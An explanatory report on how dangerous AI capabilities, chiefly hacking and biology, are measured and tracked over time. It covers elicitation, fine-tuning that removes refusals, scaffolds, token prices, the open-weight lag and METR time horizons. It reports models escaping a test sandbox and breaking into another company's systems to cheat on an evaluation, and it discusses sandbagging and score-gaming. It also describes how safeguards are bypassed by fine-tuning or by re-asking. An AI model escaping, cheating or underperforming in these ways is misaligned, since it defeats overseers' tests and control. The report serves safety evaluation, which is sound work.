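# Tracking and forecasting dangerous AI capabilities through repeated measurement

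## What it means to track a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not the system tends to do it. Examples include breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, and doing AI research with little human help. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including deception, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model escaping its machine, earning money and running copies of itself). The harms it covers are on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

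A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or a safe part of it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, runs hacking exercises. Each exercise gives a model a self-contained target system with a security weakness to find and exploit. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others, so every task has a length in human working time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). One resulting estimate is that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of this kind that take a human expert 16 minutes.

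Tracking the capability means repeating such a test on new models and new versions of old ones, and recording the results in a form that allows comparison, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Capability, propensity and risk

The hacking exercises measure capability, or what a model can do. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on who can use the model, what they intend and what safeguards are in place.

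A model can have a dangerous capability without a harmful propensity. It may obediently help a criminal, which makes it dangerous without any fault in its own tendencies, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). A model can also have both. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated test environment during an internal hacking evaluation, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident showed both the capability to break in and the propensity to use it to cheat.

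Propensity also affects capability scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will probably do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. Similarly, a model that declines to write attack code fails a hacking exercise regardless of its skill. Evaluators remove this reluctance where they can. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated, well-defended network. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run. This is a finding about capability, and AISI cautioned that it does not describe the publicly available versions of the models.

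Although harm is what matters, capability is worth measuring separately because safeguards can fail and models can misbehave. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, which makes misuse a reasonable assumption.

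Even so, a capability score is not a measure of risk. The same Trends Report says that non-experts with a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But CSIS compares this result with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. Carrying out a written plan still required materials, equipment and practical skill. A well-equipped laboratory already has these, so the same model could make more difference there than to a novice working at home. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes more generally that evaluation results cannot express risk by themselves, and adds that there is little guidance on how to use them in a risk estimate.

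### The parts of a test

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, with no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its then unreleased Astra model. The threshold's definition doesn't include a test score, so somebody has to judge which scores, on which exercises, would count as reaching it.

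The protocol is everything about a test except the model: the tasks, the prompts, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring. The budget of 2.5 million tokens in AISI's hacking exercises is part of the protocol. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its larger simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and expects that scores would keep rising with a bigger budget.

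Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the best performance they can from a model. They rewrite prompts, add tools, or improve the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through many steps. AISI spent two weeks on elicitation with one leading model and raised its score on AISI's hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens needed before.

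A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one stage of its training. Two checkpoints with the same product name can have different capabilities. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint solved a range called "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

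If a model solves a hard hacking exercise, that shows it can, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused or had a poor prompt, a missing tool or too few tokens. Tests observe only whether a model shows a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls this performance, and uses competence to mean having the capability.

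Two examples illustrate the gap. Shevlane and colleagues recalled that OpenAI's GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite, but it solved that task on every attempt when AISI removed the token cap.

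Passing a test can be much stronger evidence that a model has a skill than failing is evidence that it lacks it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model with the skill passes 60% of the time, because the set-up is imperfect, and a model without it passes 2% of the time by luck. If the odds start even, a pass moves them to 30 to 1 (0.60 divided by 0.02), which is a 97% probability that the model has the skill. A fail moves them only to about 0.4 to 1 (0.40 divided by 0.98), which leaves a 29% probability that the model has the skill. If better elicitation raises the 60% pass rate to 95%, a fail leaves a probability of about 5%. Readers therefore need to know how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the skill before they can interpret a reported failure.

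A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests for signs that models had done it unprompted and found none, though it said its automated monitor might miss some forms. A model can also appear to succeed by gaming the scoring. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has human reviewers examine runs where this may have happened, as it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

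### From a single test to a series

A test before release shows whether one model, set up in a particular way, reached a given level of capability on a given date. That may be enough for a decision about one release, but it doesn't show how fast the capability is rising or when a later model might cross a threshold. Estimating either requires a capability series, meaning results from repeated tests of successive models or versions, ordered by date.

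The trouble is that a score depends on more than the model. It depends on the version of the test, on the protocol and on the date, and there is some luck in every run. In symbols:

score = f(model, test version, protocol, date) + noise

When two scores in a series differ, any of these may be the reason:

change in score ≈ model effect + test-version effect + protocol effect + date effect + noise

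Suppose that last year's model scored 40% and this year's scores 60%, but the evaluators have also improved the tools. They rerun last year's model with the new tools and it scores 52%. Then 12 of the 20 points came from the tools and 8 from the model. (The sum is only approximate, because the effects interact. AISI found that recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, so the split can depend on which model one reruns.)

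Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reported in a July 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 20% higher on most of the company's tests than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was only two or three months older. A few weeks of elicitation then added roughly another 30%. Someone who saw only the final scores and attributed the whole rise to the new model would have badly overstated how fast the models were improving. METR has also changed how it measures models. It moved from version 1.0 of its test to version 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

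The date term covers changes that affect a test but that the testers did not make, such as a web search returning different pages or a company updating a model without renaming it. Dates can also make a plot misleading. AISI plotted each model at its original release date, although it had tested later checkpoints of some models from before 2025. Those early points may therefore be too high, and AISI warned that its charts may understate the pace of improvement in places.

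### Who does the tracking

Tracking a dangerous capability means detecting change, estimating its rate, forecasting later results, and checking the forecasts when those results arrive. AISI's work on hacking is an example of the first two. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI reported the change and said that it could not yet tell whether a faster trend had begun. A forecast must state a quantity and a date, and AISI said that its fitted curve was not a prediction, so there is no forecast to check against later results.

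Three sorts of organisation do this work, and each is badly placed for some of it. Developers have the deepest access to a model and can test it during training, but they also have products to sell. Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for developers' internal tests. Government institutes can compare models from rival companies, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes how AISI tests models both before and after release. But AISI depends on the access companies grant, often without the means to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), and it gives this as one reason why it may underestimate what models can do.

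Independent groups publish more openly. METR names the models, releases its analysis code and keeps a dated log of additions and corrections. But its capacity is limited, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the list still lacked GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had just broken AISI's trend. The series continues in other forms, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI records results that others produce, including METR's series, which has its own page, *METR Time Horizons*.

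### How the public record began

Early proposals included the idea of a continuing record. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues urged policymakers to track the development of dangerous capabilities systematically, and asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty so that progress would be visible before a model reached a dangerous level. By then ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In March 2024, METR published an example of a full protocol, with guidance on elicitation. The same year, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a suite of working tests, which *FUSE* (2026), a later evaluation framework, describes as putting the 2023 proposal into practice. By July, Phuong was describing regular runs on each new Gemini model and an early forecasting exercise. She acknowledged that the link between the tests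 and the harms they represented was still "very rough".

Until it published its Trends Report in December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. On hacking tasks suited to someone early in a security career, the best models' success rate rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%. On software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour, it rose from under 5% to over 40%. For most of the tests, AISI ran each task ten times per model, and its charts show the best model so far.

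The Trends Report has limits as a public record. AISI did not name the models and, as a sensible precaution against misuse, withheld the details of its high-risk tasks. Outsiders can therefore see the direction and rough pace of change, but they cannot separate the terms of the equation above. METR's record lets them do more of this, but over a narrower range of skills. The Trends Report's figures were also soon out of date. Five months after it came out, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks in its hacking suite on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap.

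## Why a test result goes out of date

In the spring of 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range about industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, an improvement that came without a new model release.

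With only ten attempts, luck alone would produce a gap this wide about a quarter of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones". The first completion of "Cooling Tower" makes luck a less likely explanation. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what the best models can do. Its first result was still correct for the checkpoint it tested, but no longer described the model Anthropic had in May.

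People other than the developer can also cause such a change. Customers can fine-tune a model, and so can anyone who has its weights (the numbers set during training that determine what the model does). Programmers can write better software for it, and running it can become cheaper.

### Further training by the developer

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A developer can repeat post-training without repeating pretraining. Hacking ability can also rise when developers aren't training for it, because finding and exploiting a software flaw takes much the same skills as writing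 and debugging software.

Two models from the Chinese company Z.ai show how large the effect can be. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Its page *GLM-5.3* states that both use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on benchmarks of exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Z.ai wrote that this ability had "developed faster than we expected".

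ExploitBench is a public test that gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24% when UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The size of the gain is approximate because the second score comes from the developer, Z.ai, whose set-up may have differed. Z.ai took the gain seriously enough to give only selected security partners access at first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. If Z.ai did not foresee the rise, an outside tester who had examined GLM-5.2 in June had little chance of doing so.

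### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which gives the user access to skill the model already had, or it can add skill. If evaluators tested a version that didn't refuse, their result still holds when someone later removes the refusals, because the test already measured that skill. But even that result goes out of date if fine-tuning adds skill.

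Who can fine-tune a model depends on whether its weights are public. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers. It may sell fine-tuning as a service, but it controls the training and can inspect the customer's data. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it privately for as long as they like.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data were harmless. Researchers have since designed many defences, and in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tested how well they last. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and trained each defended model on harmful examples at three different learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Earlier evaluations had typically stopped after a fixed amount of training. Zloczower and colleagues kept training, and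 in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On one model, at the highest learning rate, the defended versions finished almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, and some runs made the model more harmful only by damaging its general ability, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

Open-weight models often have few refusals to remove. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, it refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that the testers got past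 this by asking again. Evaluators should therefore treat an open-weight model as having no refusals from the day it is released.

### Fine-tuning that adds skill

OpenAI studied both effects before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes an adversary with technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers played that adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability much. Then they trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with web browsing, and the other in hacking.

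The biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer and partly because it gained new skill. On one written test, the released model had scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the human experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Fine-tuning barely changed the models' hacking ability. Their score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's closed model o3 matched or beat the fine-tuned versions on every hacking test and outscored them on average across both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group concluded that none of the modified versions had reached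 OpenAI's "High" threshold, the level below "Critical".

This result is reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but the reasons for it limit how well it applies to other models. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed time badly, misused tools and gave up too soon, and training on hacking exercises did not fix those weaknesses. A later model that is already good at long tasks may gain more from such training, and the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that some do. Wallace and colleagues also warned that they might not have reached the model's full capability, because their training data were limited and their agent software was simple.

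Work from 2026 found larger gains. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field. Their starting model already refused nothing, so the gain was in skill. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes more ordinary gains in a small open-weight model adapted for security work, where a stage of reinforcement learning added 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points on two tests of reasoning about cyber threats.

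OpenAI assumed a well-funded adversary, but an adversary may need less money than that. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026) reports that an independent team of seven people trained open-weight models to a leading level at hacking. Most of the team give only an initial for a surname, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one report.

Some developers try to make dangerous skills harder to add later by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. This has lasted better than trained refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a model with filtered training data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, whereas a few hundred steps had usually been enough to undo other safeguards. However, AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. GovAI's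 *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning partly restored what the developers of a genome model had filtered out. Such work used to take time and skill. AISI has begun testing whether coding agents can supply some of that skill, by asking them to rebuild published biological tools from limited information.

### Better tools and agent software

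A model can also do more without any change to its weights. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that prompting, tools and scaffolds could raise performance considerably without expensive retraining. Later experiments support this, but the gains vary widely.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger gains. The study allowed a would-be attacker only eight hours on one high-end AI chip, and no outside help, to improve a hacking agent. The agent's performance on a set of practice exercises rose by more than 40% relative to where it began. (A relative gain of 40% would take a score of 50% to 70%.) Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked, keep what succeeded and try again. AISI got a smaller gain of the same kind, nearly 10 percentage points, from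 two weeks of elicitation.

METR looked for a similar gain and did not find one. Sceptics had suggested that its time horizons were too low because it used simple scaffolds, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had put great effort into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. So METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared each with the same model in one of its own scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that when METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex did so in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR attributes the lack of improvement to the fact that people mostly use these products interactively and correct them along the way, while its tests leave the model to work alone.

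These findings conflict less than they seem to. The attacker in the study by Wei and colleagues could tune an agent to one kind of task, whereas METR compared general-purpose scaffolds that were all reasonably good. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark can beat a generalist one. Adding a first competent scaffold probably improves results a lot, specialising it improves them further, and swapping one good general scaffold for another changes them little.

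Swapping the scaffold can change how many tokens a model uses to solve a task, even if it doesn't raise the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several scaffolds on the same models and found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### Falling prices

A test result can go out of date when tokens become cheaper, because most tests set a budget and the result only shows what a model can do within it. An attacker with the same money can then let the model work for longer or try more often, and either can let it succeed at a task it failed in the test.

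AISI's July 2026 comparison shows how fast prices can fall. AISI compared each pair of models on tasks that both solved every time, which holds performance constant. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. A full 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The range prices are a less fair comparison because DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the attack.

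Suppose a model succeeds at some attack once in a hundred attempts. At $85 per attempt, $850 buys ten attempts. The chance that at least one works is about 10%, so an evaluator who ran all ten would most likely see only failures. At $1.19 per attempt, the same $850 buys 714 attempts, and at least one is almost certain to succeed.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that failing carries no penalty. That is realistic for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer. It is much less realistic for an attack on a live network, where hundreds of failed attempts would attract attention. Wallace and colleagues made this point when they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of their professional-level exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 example of what work on published code costs. It reports that Epoch AI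 used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and that the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

### How capability spreads

A test of a closed model can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a government institute finds that a closed model can attack corporate networks, but accepts its release because the developer monitors users and blocks misuse. That decision assumes people can get the capability only through the developer's safeguards. Once someone publishes an open-weight model with similar ability, people can avoid those safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the weights they have already downloaded.

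AISI measures this delay by finding the closed model that an open-weight model most resembles and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it estimated the lag on cyber tasks at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gave the ranges less weight because it had few of them. CAISI separately matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' capabilities, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

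The next open-weight model that UK AISI tested was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot released it on 16 July, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 completed the same range in 1 of 10 attempts, but it was still well short of the leading models. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of the range on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models did so on about half of the 41 flaws.

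A first success is therefore a poor guide to when open-weight models will be as reliable. The lag depends on the skill measured. GLM-5.3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, 84.5% to 83.8%, but was far behind at exploiting them, with 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

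It is also unclear whether the gap is still closing. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 7 months in cyber capability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. It had estimated the lag in overall capability at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the difference between AISI's cyber estimate of 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI's 6 to 7 doesn't show that the gap is widening. Both series support the planning assumption that, in well under a year, someone will be able to run a model without safeguards that has much of the best closed models' hacking ability.

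### Results that last

Many changes to a model make little difference, and a tester who treated every update as a new model would waste a lot of effort. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that cyber benchmark scores improved only modestly when Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly at cyber tasks. OpenAI's costly attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking produced no clear gain.

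Training a model for one purpose can make it worse at another, and moving it into new software can also lower its performance. The reinforcement learning that improved the small security model's reasoning also lowered its score on a test of security knowledge by 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan until its last step.

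A result can also remain valid because it allowed for later changes. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research, or from models copying themselves and operating outside anyone's control. It later tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. That estimate was on trend, and the earlier conclusion held. METR also checked that OpenAI had not changed the model's design, training incentives or access in ways that would matter for these risks.

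How long such a margin lasts depends on the rate of progress. If a model can handle tasks one-eighth as long as those that would cause concern, and that length doubles every five months, the margin lasts for three doublings, or 15 months. A sudden improvement like the one AISI saw between two checkpoints, or a successful fine-tune, would shorten that. Testers can adjust only for changes they know about, and several of the most important ones happen where testers can't see them.

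| What changes | Who controls it | Would the original tester notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | The developer | The developer would. An outside tester would need to be told, or to receive the new checkpoint. |
| A customer fine-tunes a closed-weight model | The customer, through the developer's service | The developer could, by inspecting the data and testing the result. An outside tester would not. |
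| Someone fine-tunes an open-weight model | Anyone who has downloaded the weights | No, unless that person publishes the model or misuse comes to light. |
| Tools and agent software improve | Developers, customers and independent programmers | Yes for public software, though only a new test would show its effect. No for private software. |
| Running the model becomes cheaper | Developers, hosting companies and chip makers | Yes for advertised prices. No for the costs of someone running it privately. |
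| An open-weight model catches up with a closed one | A rival developer | Yes, because the release is public, but someone must test it to learn how close it is. |

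## Choosing what to measure

A safety margin of three doublings, as in the example above, requires a test that measures how far a model is from the level that would cause concern. A pass-or-fail test can't do this, because a model far below that level fails, and so does a model that will cross it after one more round of training.

Tests with many steps show how sudden the change can be. Suppose a simulated attack has 32 steps, which a model must complete in order, and the model has the same chance of success at every step. Its chance of finishing is that number multiplied by itself 32 times. Four such models would do as follows:

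| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing in one attempt | Chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | Over 99% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% gets more than twice as far on average before failing. But an evaluator who runs ten attempts and records only completions will probably see none either before or after the improvement. At 98% per step, the model finishes about half the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, so actual results will follow this pattern less closely.

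A graded measure rises as models improve, even while they all fail the hardest task. The simplest is the percentage of tasks a model passes within a fixed budget. Evaluators usually report results this way, according to a July 2026 review of capability metrics by METR. The percentage is easy to compute, but a score of 40% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks, and the score stops rising once models pass nearly all of them.

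### Time horizon

A time horizon turns a pass rate into a length of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and the longest tasks took many hours.

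METR then timed people on the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, worked in the same software environment as the models, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

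Each model attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to that decline:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

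Suppose, with invented data, that a test has four tasks that take people 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes, and that a model makes eight attempts at each task and succeeds on 7, 5, 3 and 1 of them, respectively. The best-fitting curve has h = 32 minutes and β = 0.9 and predicts success rates of 87%, 65%, 35% and 13%, close to the observed ones. The 50% horizon is therefore 32 minutes, although no task had that length. The 80% horizon is 32 × (1/4)^(1/0.9), or about 7 minutes.

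Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Over the whole period, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

In January 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that people can safely hand a model any four-hour task, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. METR's test is too small to measure horizons at 99% reliability, which Kwa estimated would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, almost none of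 them faulty.

For a dangerous capability, the right success rate to use depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. If the attacker can keep trying, a 50% horizon is informative and may even be too strict. If the attacker has only one chance, the 80% horizon is more relevant. The two horizons are not independent evidence, because both come from the same two-parameter curve, and Kwa warned that improvement on the hardest tasks can lower the estimate for reliable performance.

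### How precise a horizon is

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Understanding AI reported that the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Locating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

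When a model scores near the top of a test, a few tasks or the choice of formula can change the result a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, shows this for Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was then about 12 hours. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of research tasks of a kind the model is generally good at, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, which suggests that leaked answers were not the main cause.

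Barry also edited the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fitting procedure has to flatten the whole curve. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

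The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

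*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

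If METR's human testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would double, but the ratio between two models' horizons and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change both. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks. If METR had, the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the published one. Kwa reported that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, had raised a related worry because most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

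An evaluator can therefore rely more on the trend than on the latest horizon. Error in the latest horizon is a problem for any threshold stated in hours. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it alone could make the estimated crossing date wrong by about five months in either direction.

### Whether the tasks are realistic

The most common criticism of METR's tasks is that they are too clean. Each has clear instructions, needs little background knowledge and is scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by checking their longer tasks for 16 signs of "messiness", such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these signs and none had more than 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. For tasks of a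 given length, each additional sign lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

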